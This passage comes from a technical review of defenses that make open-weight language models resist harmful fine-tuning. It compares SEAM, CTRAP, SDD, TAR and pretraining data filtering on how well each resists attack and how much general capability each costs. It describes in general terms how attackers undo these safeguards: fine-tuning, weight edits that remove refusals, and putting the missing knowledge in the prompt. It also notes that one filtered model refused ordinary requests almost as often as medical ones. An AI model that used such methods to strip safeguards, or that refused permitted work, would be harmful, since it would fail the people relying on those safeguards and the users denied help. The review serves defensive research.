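The TamperBench software also includes new implementations of seven defenses, so researchers can apply them to models other than those the defenses' developers released. Two of these defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, harmed general capability especially badly. The MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models with either defense fell to between 7% and 9%, slightly below random guessing.

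CTRL rewrites the answers in a training set to make them more predictable to a language model (lower in perplexity), on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. Training on the rewritten data is meant to make the model harder to corrupt later. When Hossain and colleagues tested CTRL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the harmfulness score after a fine-tuning attack from 0.58 to 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1.

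The MMLU-Pro score is low because the model always repeated the reasoning and answer from one of the solved examples in the prompt and ignored the actual question. Such a model would be right around one time in ten, when the copied letter happened to be correct. The score is therefore very weak evidence of how much the model knows.

Regrading by content wouldn't fix this problem. A judge can credit a model that writes "Mitochondria" instead of "C", but a copied answer to an economics question is wrong when the real question is about biology. Asking the same questions without solved examples would be more informative. There is some reason to expect a better result, because the model's answers were about as helpful as before when Hossain and colleagues graded them with the scoring guide from the CTRL study.

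Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the same kind of data without CTRL's rewriting. The data combined three public collections: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions and answers, and BeaverTails, the safety collection that Rosati and colleagues used for RepNoise. The MMLU-Pro score again dropped sharply, so Hossain and colleagues conclude that the damage isn't specific to CTRL.

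Anyone comparing only the original model with the CTRL model would have attributed the whole loss to tamper resistance, when plain fine-tuning was enough to produce it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has already had extensive instruction training, and several more passes over a smaller and simpler set of instructions can easily make it worse. Any defense that includes a round of fine-tuning carries this risk, which is important when interpreting other studies.

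The control can't show whether CTRL's rewriting does extra damage, because once a model is copying examples and scoring near chance, its score can hardly fall further. It does show that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to cause a large loss. Measuring any additional effect of CTRL would require comparing the two versions after gentler training that left the plain one still able to answer the questions.

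The result also does not apply directly to TAR, which uses different data and has a retain loss meant to prevent this sort of damage. But it strengthens the case for running the missing TAR control, in which λ_TR is set to zero.

### T-Vaccine and the question of when to measure

T-Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, as harmful fine-tuning might, and trains only the layers that matter most for safety. Its low score at release is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model as downloaded, but its developers didn't intend it to be judged on its performance at release.

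They designed the defense for a different situation, in which a customer fine-tunes the model for a particular task and some harmful examples get into the data. The defense succeeds if the model does the task well and still behaves safely. When Hossain and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on Llama-2-7B, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, the model reached 91.2% accuracy on the customer's task and gave harmful answers 7% of the time. The developers had reported 92.4% and about 15%, so the new implementation did at least as well on safety and nearly as well on the task.

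A model can thus score below chance on MMLU-Pro at release, as T-Vaccine did on Llama models, while a model with the same defense can do well after fine-tuning on a single task. The second result is poor evidence of general ability, because the customer's training data teaches the model the kind of answer the test requires. It doesn't show whether the model can still answer questions about law or physics. The developers' measure, performance after fine-tuning, may be good enough for a service that sells only the fine-tuned model. An open-weight release is different because many people will use the model without fine-tuning it.

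SDD, another of the seven, is designed to make the model lose general ability when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. Hossain and colleagues saw MMLU-Pro fall after attacks with 50 and 100 examples, which for this method counts as evidence that it works. Reports of capability loss therefore need to state whether it was measured before or after an attack.

### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

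Hossain and colleagues found that a defense's published training settings can work badly on a different model, although researchers who test someone else's defense usually keep them. CTRL's published setting of 50 passes over the training data made the model forget much of what it had learned before, so they used 5. SDD gave little protection at its published learning rate, so they had to raise the rate by a factor of 40.

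TamperBench also searched systematically for better settings for two defenses, Booster and TAR-V, with 30 trials each. Booster trains the model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning would achieve as little as possible. TAR-V is a simplified version of TAR from T-Vaccine's code. It simulates an attack of one plain gradient step, while the original TAR simulates 64 steps with a more powerful optimizer.

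Tuning reduced the loss of general capability in five of six cases. Without changes to the basic methods, Booster's loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 14 points to 8, and TAR-V's fell from 13 to 7.

The search chose the settings that left the model least harmful after an attack, without considering capability. That makes the improvement in capability more convincing, because the trial wasn't picked for a lucky capability score. The improvement is also somewhat surprising. If a defense always had to give up capability to gain resistance, searching for resistance alone should usually have made the loss worse. The default settings were apparently bad enough that one could improve on them without this trade-off.

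So the capability loss from a single test of a defense with its default settings is best treated as an upper estimate of the loss the method has to cause, and it can be a large overestimate. But tuning didn't eliminate the loss, and the remaining 7 or 8 points are substantial on this test. For a model that starts at 45%, they would be more than a fifth of the margin above chance.

It is unclear how far this applies to the original TAR. TAR-V uses the same general idea but simulates one step of fine-tuning instead of 64. This is a much weaker requirement, and training for less resistance may well reduce general capability less. Tuning the full method in the same way would take a lot of compute, since each trial could require tens of thousands of steps of simulated fine-tuning.

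### TamperTest: multiplying safety by capability

TamperBench reports harmfulness and capability as separate numbers. Dahlgren and Muhamed combine them in TamperTest, which follows a model through 500 steps of fine-tuning on biology data and tests it at the start and after every 100 steps. At each point t, safety is the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The overall score is

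score = (1/T) · ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

where T is the length of the attack. (The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the published scores make sense only with it.)

Multiplying the two numbers is meant to prevent a useless model from scoring well, because the product is close to zero if either number is. The multiplication happens at each step, not at the end, so both numbers have to be high at the same step.

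Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. The table shows eight of them, plus a calculated score for random guessing that assumes four options per question.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.194 |
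| Random guessing (calculated) | 0.188 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last, below random guessing. Its average safety over the attack was 0.917 and its average capability only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model got just 8% of the hazardous questions right, whereas a model that knew no biology and guessed would get 25% right, for a safety of 0.75. It is hard to score as low as 8% on a four-option test without failing to give usable answers, so the high safety score isn't a sign of especially thorough forgetting. The capability score is also well below chance.

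The example settings for TamperTest specify the corrected biosecurity model, which scored 54.7% on the retain questions in the TAR paper. Both the attack and the test format probably contributed to the gap. Attacked TAR models do badly on general questions, and the score is an average over the whole attack. TamperTest also takes answers from the text the model writes, and TAR models often struggle with basic fluency, according to the page for the LLM GAT model collection.

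There is a small inconsistency in TAR's total, which is 0.145 in the results table but 0.161 in the text. Multiplying the two averages gives neither:

0.917 × 0.144 = 0.132

This isn't necessarily an error, because the average of a product is higher than the product of the averages when the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. TAR ranks last on both totals.

Most of the other differences among the Llama models are too small to interpret. Training the undefended Llama on 4 examples per step instead of 8 changed its score by 0.022. Latent adversarial training scored only 0.005 above that model, and circuit breaking scored 0.019 below it. The base models also differ, because both defenses were applied to Llama 3 and the undefended model is Llama 3.1. We can be fairly confident only that TAR did far worse than the others, though Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial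 training achieves the best balance among the defenses.

### What the product hides

The product catches TAR because TAR is an extreme case. It is much less reliable for a defense that does moderate damage. Suppose an undefended model has a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.60 throughout an attack, and a defense changes these to 0.75 and 0.40:

0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30

The total scores are identical, although the defended model has lost 20 of the 35 points by which the original exceeded chance. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the defense made no difference.

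Averaging capability over time also hides when it was lost. Suppose another model also has a safety of 0.75, but its capability starts at 0.60 and falls steadily to 0.20 during the attack. Its average capability is 0.40, so it also scores 0.30. For people who use the model as released, it is as good as the undefended one, and only the attacker ends up with a bad model. The model that was at 0.40 from the beginning is worse for everybody. A developer would strongly prefer the model that starts at 0.60, but both get the same score.

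In some cases the product even rewards general damage. Take a model that has the same accuracy, a, on hazardous and ordinary questions. Its safety is 1 − a and its capability is a, so its score is a(1 − a), which is highest when a is 50%. A crude defense that lowered accuracy on everything from 70% to 50% would *raise* the score:

0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

This could partly explain why Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than the larger Qwen3 4B. A smaller model that knows less about hazardous biology gets a higher safety score even if it doesn't resist tampering, though Dahlgren and Muhamed take the result as a sign that tamper resistance doesn't depend on size. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect in TamperBench. After attacks, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters seemed less harmful than one with 8 billion (0.69 against 0.83). The two refused about equally often, but the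 smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that users who care more about either safety or capability can raise the two to different powers before multiplying. This would change how much a capability loss lowers the score, but it still wouldn't show whether the defense or the attack caused the loss. Comparing capability at step 0 with that of the same model before the defense would show this directly. TamperTest already measures and plots each defended model's capability at step 0, so it would only need to also test the exact model that each defense started from.

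TamperBench has a milder version of the same problem, because it requires a successful attack to preserve 90% of the defended model's MMLU-Pro score. An attack on the undefended Llama has to keep the score above about 40%, while an attack on the TAR model has to keep it above only about 16%. An attack on the TAR model can therefore count as successful even if the resulting model is of little use to anyone.

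## Defenses that make the model collapse when it is attacked

Some developers try to make the capability loss occur in the attacked model instead of the released one. The released model should work as well as an undefended one, but fine-tuning it on harmful data should leave it unable to do much of anything. Testing this requires comparing the released model with the same model before the defense was applied, and comparing the defended and undefended models after the same attack.

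### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) tried to make a pretrained model no better a starting point for learning a harmful task than random weights. Their method, MLAC, simulates fine-tuning on the harmful task and adjusts the original model so that the fine-tuning fails. Tamirisa and colleagues later adapted MLAC as a baseline for TAR.

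Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. MLAC was meant to keep the model good at identifying a person's profession while making it hard to train to identify their gender. After MLAC, fine-tuning the model to identify gender worked no better than training from random weights. The defended model identified professions better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had included training on that task, and the researchers tested no other abilities.

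MLAC trains on the profession task partly to keep the whole network from unlearning, so its "self-destructing" models aren't meant to collapse. Later defenses aim for this general unlearning, but only after an attack.

### SEAM: making harmful and ordinary training pull in opposite directions

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced SEAM, which minimizes

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harm, g_benign)

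- L_unlearn falls as harmful answers become less likely.
- L_refuse is the ordinary next-token loss on refusals to the same harmful prompts.
- g_harm and g_benign are the gradients of the model's loss on harmful answers and on ordinary instruction data. Their cosine is −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The cosine term sets the trap. An attacker's training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η · g_harm. For a small step, the loss on ordinary text becomes approximately

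L_benign(θ) − η · ‖g_harm‖ · ‖g_benign‖ · cos(g_harm, g_benign)

A training step on the harmful data makes the model better at ordinary text if the cosine is positive and worse if it is negative.

Each step the attacker takes does little damage, so L_unlearn starts the attacker further from the goal, where reaching it takes more steps and does more damage. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced general ability much. Without L_refuse, the model scored close to random guessing before any attack.

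No term in this objective directly keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. The ordinary data affects only the direction of a gradient. The refusals, like those in RepNoise's stability term, contain no law or arithmetic. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that training on refusals preserved general ability better than training on ordinary data did.

The table gives average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-easy and HellaSwag. The last two columns are from the attack with the highest learning rate in the main series.

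| Model | Undefended | SEAM, before attack | Points lost | Undefended, after attack | SEAM, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.6% | 50.8% | 0.8 | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.1% | 59.3% | 0.8 | 53.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.9% | 63.3% | 2.6 | 56.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 54.8% | 51.0% | 3.8 | 48.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.5% | 55.2% | 6.3 | 57.0% | 26.0% |

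Every SEAM model fell to about the level of guessing when attacked, while the undefended models lost between 1 and 10 points. In the published examples, a strongly attacked Llama-2 model writes long strings of "the", "to" and "a".

Wang and colleagues conclude that SEAM preserves general performance, but their main results cover only Llama-2. In the appendix, Llama-3.1 8B lost 6.3 points before any attack, or about 17% of its above-chance accuracy if guessing scores 25%. The learning rate used for the defense doesn't obviously explain this larger loss, because Qwen2.5 3B was trained at twice the rate and lost only 0.8 points.

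Weaker attacks left the models partly usable, though they mostly still refused harmful requests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its average accuracy stays above 30%. No attack in their main series on Llama-2 produced a compromised model, but a few of their other attacks did. When the attacker used kinds of harm that the defense had not trained on, the mildest attack left Llama-2 with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and an accuracy of 49.7%. Another attack left Llama-3.2 3B with a harmfulness score of 17.5% and an accuracy of 40.4%. That harmfulness score is still far below the 77.4% that the undefended Llama-3.2 3B reached after the same attack.

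The trap also depends on the attacker using fine-tuning. An attack that directly edits the weights to remove refusals succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, but its accuracy never rose above 25.8%. However, an attacker who ruins one copy doesn't need to repair it, and can go back to the original download and try a gentler attack.

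All the capability scores for the released model come from multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues also used GSM8K and AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, but only after fine-tuning the models for those tasks. SEAM scored 17.3% on GSM8K, compared with 18.8% for the undefended Llama-2, and 43.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.4%. These results show that the model can still learn to write good answers, but they don't establish whether it does so as downloaded. Some other evidence is encouraging. The model's sample refusals before an attack are fluent, and it wrongly refused 16% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 24% for the original model.

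### CTRAP: training the model to repeat one word

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, define collapse more literally. Their collapse loss is low when the model predicts the same fixed word, such as "error", whatever text comes before it:

ℓ_collapse(θ) = average of −ln p(error | preceding text)

The defense, whose name is short for "collapse trap", then minimizes

ℓ_align(θ) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α · ∇ℓ_harm(θ))

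The first term trains the model on safe answers to harmful prompts and on ordinary conversations. The second simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and measures how close the resulting model is to repeating "error". Training therefore moves the model toward weights that work normally but collapse after one step of harmful fine-tuning.

Yi and colleagues built CTRAP into Llama-2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma-2 9B. They fine-tuned each model on a harmless task and compared its accuracy on that task with that of models that had the same safety training without the trap. They did not publish benchmark scores for the released models.

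| Task after harmless fine-tuning | Model | Without the trap | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling a film review positive or negative | Average of three | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Sorting news into four categories | Average of three | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-2 7B | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| | Gemma-2 9B | 50.7% | 53.8% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the trap well, and the TAR experiments lacked this sort of control. But it doesn't measure any damage from the 20 passes of safety training that both models went through, and ordinary fine-tuning was enough to ruin a model in the CTRL experiment. The first two tasks also require answers of only a word or two. The scores therefore don't show how much worse the downloaded CTRAP model is than the original Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

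The evidence of collapse is also indirect. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Gemma gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time with CTRAP and 65.5% without it. In the published examples, the attacked model begins to answer a harmful prompt and then repeats "error" hundreds of times. A model that broke down only on harmful prompts would get the same harmfulness scores and keep its general ability. Yi and colleagues report no general benchmark results after an attack that could rule this out.

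The paper plots the collapse loss on general text and treats its sharp rise during harmful fine-tuning as a sign that the trap has worked. But by the paper's formula, the loss should fall when the trap works, because a lower loss means the model is closer to repeating "error". The loss may have been plotted with the opposite sign.

The trap only partly worked on Llama-2. After training on 500 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 30.7% of the time, compared with 52.6% without the trap. The experiments also assume that the attacker uploads data to a company that controls the training settings, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose those settings.

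### SDD: good answers to the wrong questions

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) use ordinary fine-tuning on about 8,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. For instance, a request for help with cyberbullying gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A separate model compares the meaning of each prompt and answer, and the researchers replace any answer that is too closely related to its prompt.

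Chen and colleagues reason that an attacker must make harmful answers more likely than the answers the model currently gives. If those current answers are examples of good general writing, lowering their probability should damage the model's writing in general.

This argument seems to imply that harmful fine-tuning should also damage the general ability of an ordinary chat model, whose refusals are also well written and also become less probable. Yet the undefended Llama-2 in the SEAM experiments lost very little general ability. The accompanying theorem doesn't resolve this, because it shows only that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general accuracy under certain conditions, not that SDD creates those conditions.

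The results are nonetheless striking. OpenBookQA, in the table below, is a set of elementary science questions with four options each.

| Model | Test | Undefended | SDD, before attack | SDD, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (pretrained only) | MMLU | 38.9% | 45.8% | 25.8% |
| | OpenBookQA | 31.4% | 31.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama-2 7B chat | MMLU | 46.4% | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| | OpenBookQA | 33.4% | 33.0% | 13.8% |

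The chat model is the better test of capability loss at release, and its scores hardly changed. The pretrained model gained 7 points on MMLU, but it had no previous instruction training. Training on almost any set of good answers might have helped it, so the defense could have reduced its capability even though its score rose.

Chen and colleagues don't report what the same attack does to the undefended models' scores, so they can't show how much of the fall is due to SDD. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, and the evidence on ordinary writing is a case study in which the model writes a biography of Sherlock Holmes. They also don't test harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a model with this training might well answer with something unrelated.

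### Accidental and intended loss

TAR models also lose general ability when someone attacks them. Tamirisa and colleagues found low retain accuracy after attacks and consider it acceptable, since the attacker is left with the bad model. TAR's objective doesn't train for this loss, so it is a side effect that suits the defender. The objectives of SEAM and CTRAP each include a term that trains for collapse. SDD is in between. It is meant to make the model collapse, but it trains only on mismatched answers and relies on the attack to cause the collapse.

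Before an attack, any capability loss is accidental in all four defenses.

The side effect also makes TAR's protection harder to interpret. If an attacked model can no longer answer questions about law, its failure on virology questions doesn't show that its virology knowledge was especially well protected. The same is true of SEAM after a strong attack, although SEAM is meant to protect the model by causing this general failure.

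An honest user needs to know which data triggers the damage, whether or not the developer intended it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that, with TAR, harmless data can trigger the damage if that data overlaps with the forget set, which includes ordinary cell biology.

SEAM did better in a test of this kind. When harmful examples made up 20% of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data, its average accuracy stayed at 50.8%. It also remained fairly safe, with a harmfulness score of 9.5% compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. SEAM's harmful data consists of answers to requests such as how to poison someone. A hospital's files are much less likely to contain such answers than cell biology. A SEAM model trained to resist fine-tuning on virology might lose more accuracy when fine-tuned on those files.

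Yi and colleagues found that mixed data activates CTRAP's trap more gradually than purely harmful data does. Their main results for mixed data include only harmfulness scores, so they don't show how well the model still performs the honest user's task.

### Is the cost before an attack really near zero?

The developers' own multiple-choice tests show almost no capability loss in Llama-2, but this doesn't hold for all models, since Llama-3.1 8B lost 6.3 points with SEAM. In a separate experiment, RepNoise also caused a larger loss in Llama-3 than in Llama-2, so Llama-2 looks like a poor guide to newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that how well a defense works depends on the model's architecture and its existing safety training. The capability loss could easily depend on them too.

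Another reason for caution about the SEAM comparison is an apparent conflict with earlier TAR results. Wang and colleagues write that the general performance of all the defended models "remains intact before the attack". One of those models used TAR at a tamper-resistance weight of 4, but Tamirisa and colleagues measured an average loss of more than 10 points at weights of 3 and 4. Perhaps TAR did less damage to Llama-2, or the new version of TAR was weaker. Wang and colleagues may also have used "intact" loosely to describe a graph.

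The missing writing tests matter more, because multiple-choice scores can't rule out a large loss of fluency, as the tests of TAR showed. SEAM's sample answers make such a severe failure unlikely on Llama-2, but there is no comparable evidence for the Llama-3 models, which lost more on multiple-choice tests. An easy way to check would be to run MT-Bench and GSM8K on the released models and their originals, without further fine-tuning.

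There is little independent evidence. The capability figures for SEAM and CTRAP come from the groups that developed them. Hossain and colleagues tested SDD and found support for the main idea, but they needed 40 times the published learning rate to get much protection. Chen and colleagues reported almost no capability loss at the published rate, and training at the higher rate could plausibly reduce capability more, even before any attack.

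## Filtering pretraining data and distilling: resistance built by training anew

The defenses above change a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer can instead remove that material from the pretraining data, so that the weights contain little for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text on hazardous biology. Their results are good evidence that a model can resist tampering without losing much general ability, although the models they trained are weak by current standards.

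### The two filters

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first stage used 500 billion tokens from English web pages. The second stage, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and half from more specialized text, mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and instructions with answers.

The first filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers related to the WMDP biosecurity questions. The second filter, a small classifier, clears the flagged documents that look harmless.

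For the strongly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues used only the list and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. For the weakly filtered model, they used the same pretraining filter but added the classifier during annealing, which removed 4.96% of the documents at that stage. They then filled the gap in its annealing data with documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same.

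Both versions of the filter remove a lot of harmless text. Even the weak one removed a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data. Training was identical apart from the data, so the unfiltered model is a proper control, which the studies of TAR mostly lacked. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

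### General ability

The table includes two new tests. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work, so guessing scores 50%. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). The scores come from the model card *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. The WMDP column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

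| Model | MMLU | Share of above-chance MMLU accuracy lost | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | WMDP biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9% | – | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% |
| Weak filter | 44.8% | Under 1% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| Strong filter | 43.2% | 9% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 35.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 43.6% | 7% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 50.5% | 29.5% |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 42.7% | 11% | 76.2% | 51.9% | 54.9% | 27.4% |

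The weak filter did not measurably lower scores on MMLU, PIQA or HellaSwag, and the strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. By comparison, TAR removed 17–30% of the above-chance accuracy on its retain questions. Circuit breaking's largest drop was on HellaSwag, where the model lost 5.3 points, or 17% of its above-chance accuracy.

O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated capabilities, but EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, says that the strong filter slightly lowers MMLU scores.

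The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably doesn't mean that filtering improves reading. The unfiltered model scored 63.0% on this test before annealing and 47.1% afterwards, so the score can change a lot for reasons other than filtering. The average of the other three tests rises by 0.1 points with the weak filter and falls by 0.8 with the strong one.

The unfiltered model also had less general capability to lose than the Llama-3 model used for TAR. It scored 20 points above chance on MMLU, about half of Llama-3's margin.

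The bigger gap in the evidence is writing quality, where TAR's worst losses appeared. These models had no instruction training, and EleutherAI warns that they often fall into repetition and don't follow instructions, so a conversation test would be a poor measure of the filter's effect. There is less reason to expect filtering to garble writing, because the model still learns by ordinary next-token prediction and no later step scrambles its activations, but this has not been measured.

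### Does a stronger filter cost more?

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues compare all four combinations of the two filters. The last column below averages two versions of the biosecurity test, one in which the model sees all the answer options and one in which it rates each answer separately.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU after pretraining | MMLU after annealing | Biosecurity score |
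|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.8% | 44.9% | 39.7% |
| Weak | Weak | 41.0% | 43.9% | 30.5% |
| Weak | Strong | 41.0% | 43.2% | 31.0% |
| Strong | Weak | 43.5% | 44.8% | 30.4% |
| Strong | Strong | 43.5% | 43.2% | 29.9% |

After pretraining, the strongly filtered model scored higher on MMLU than the unfiltered one, while the weakly filtered model scored lower. It would be strange if removing some biology hurt general knowledge and removing more helped it, so these differences are probably variation between training runs. If so, that variation can easily be a point or two, and the strong filter's final loss of 1.7 points could be mostly chance.

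The results weakly suggest that the annealing filter matters more than the pretraining filter. The stronger annealing filter gave a lower MMLU score with either pretraining filter, by 0.8 points in one case and 1.6 in the other. This may be because the annealing data is rich in scientific papers and the weak filter's replacements add back some scientific text.

EleutherAI also released a model trained on more lightly filtered data, with only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents removed. This achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in biosecurity knowledge. The model scored 44.1% on MMLU, so removing far less data didn't preserve noticeably more general knowledge. In TAR, by contrast, raising the tamper-resistance weight from 1 to 4 lowered the score by 7.8 points.

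### Losses in neighboring biology

A small change in MMLU score could hide a large loss in knowledge of harmless biology. High-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics make up about 5% of the questions. If accuracy in those subjects fell by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only about one point.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects outside biology. They plot the results without listing the numbers, and conclude that there is no apparent net loss outside biology. That conclusion leaves room for a loss within it. (The 53 subjects still include clinical knowledge and professional medicine, which the filter might also affect.)

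Two studies of smaller models measured this spillover more directly. Both removed medicine from the training data and treated biology as the closest subject to preserve. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters and measured their loss on the correct answers to test questions, which is higher when a model assigns those answers lower probability. For the largest model, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions (about a third as much) and only 0.03 on general ones.

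Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases within them. Across removal rates from 3% to 50% of all tokens, hiding words and phrases consistently harmed biology performance less than dropping documents did, for the same harm to medicine. In the largest models, it reduced biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects.

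Rathi and Radford also trained these models to follow instructions and had another language model grade their written answers. They found no major drop in the grades on ordinary, non-medical requests, which suggests that filtering doesn't ruin writing, at least at 1.8 billion parameters. The larger models haven't had this sort of fluency test.

### How much resistance filtering gives

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, whereas most attacks on TAR ran for 500 to 1,000 steps. The filtered models' scores on the biosecurity questions rose during the attack but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking on its own failed quickly, even under fine-tuning on harmless text, which didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all.

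They point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think an attacker may find it harder to get good data, because the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

The smaller studies found much less resistance. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, although hiding individual tokens raised this to 13 times. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning undid document filtering.

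The studies disagree partly because of how they measure an attack's success. The smaller studies count an attack as successful when the filtered model predicts the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. A model could plausibly reach that level by learning the papers' style and vocabulary, long before it could answer expert questions. The unfiltered models in these studies were also small, which made their performance easier to match.

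Filtering may protect other kinds of model even less. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that attackers could reverse the effects of filtering relatively easily in protein models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even a perfect filter guarantees only that the weights don't depend on the removed data, and doesn't determine how quickly the model would learn that data later. In one experiment, rescaling some of the weights changed the speed of later learning without changing the released model's behavior.

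Glarou and Jaggi tried to slow relearning by adding active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the removed medical text less likely. At 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Compared with filtering alone, the loss was 0.03 higher on general web text and 0.15 higher on biology questions.

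Strengthening the suppression at first added a lot of resistance with little loss of general ability, but further strengthening mostly damaged general ability. This resembles TAR's diminishing returns, except that here the trade-off improved with model size. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

All of these follow-ups used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot tried filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it lowered the model's hacking score by less than 10 points. Hacking may be harder to filter out than virology because so much of it relies on ordinary programming.

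### Knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of its missing knowledge.

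Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. It also brought back the loss of general ability that filtering had mostly avoided:

| Defense | MMLU | Share of above-chance MMLU accuracy lost | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 43.2% | 9% | 55.9% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 39.5% | 27% | 48.0% |
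| Strong filter and circuit breaking with LAT | 42.1% | 14% | 56.2% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking with LAT | 43.5% | 7% | 55.8% |

The worst combination lost about the same share of its MMLU margin as TAR lost on its retain questions. Adding LAT avoided most of this loss, so the loss depends heavily on how a developer combines the defenses. None of the combinations resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

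### Refusals and other behavior

Filtering removes facts but doesn't teach a model to refuse, and it seems poorly suited to removing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered version, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for behavior that takes no special knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

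A developer who wants refusals has to train them in after filtering, and the filter can affect how well this works. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model pretrained with hidden tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model pretrained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which makes it much less useful in a way MMLU wouldn't detect.

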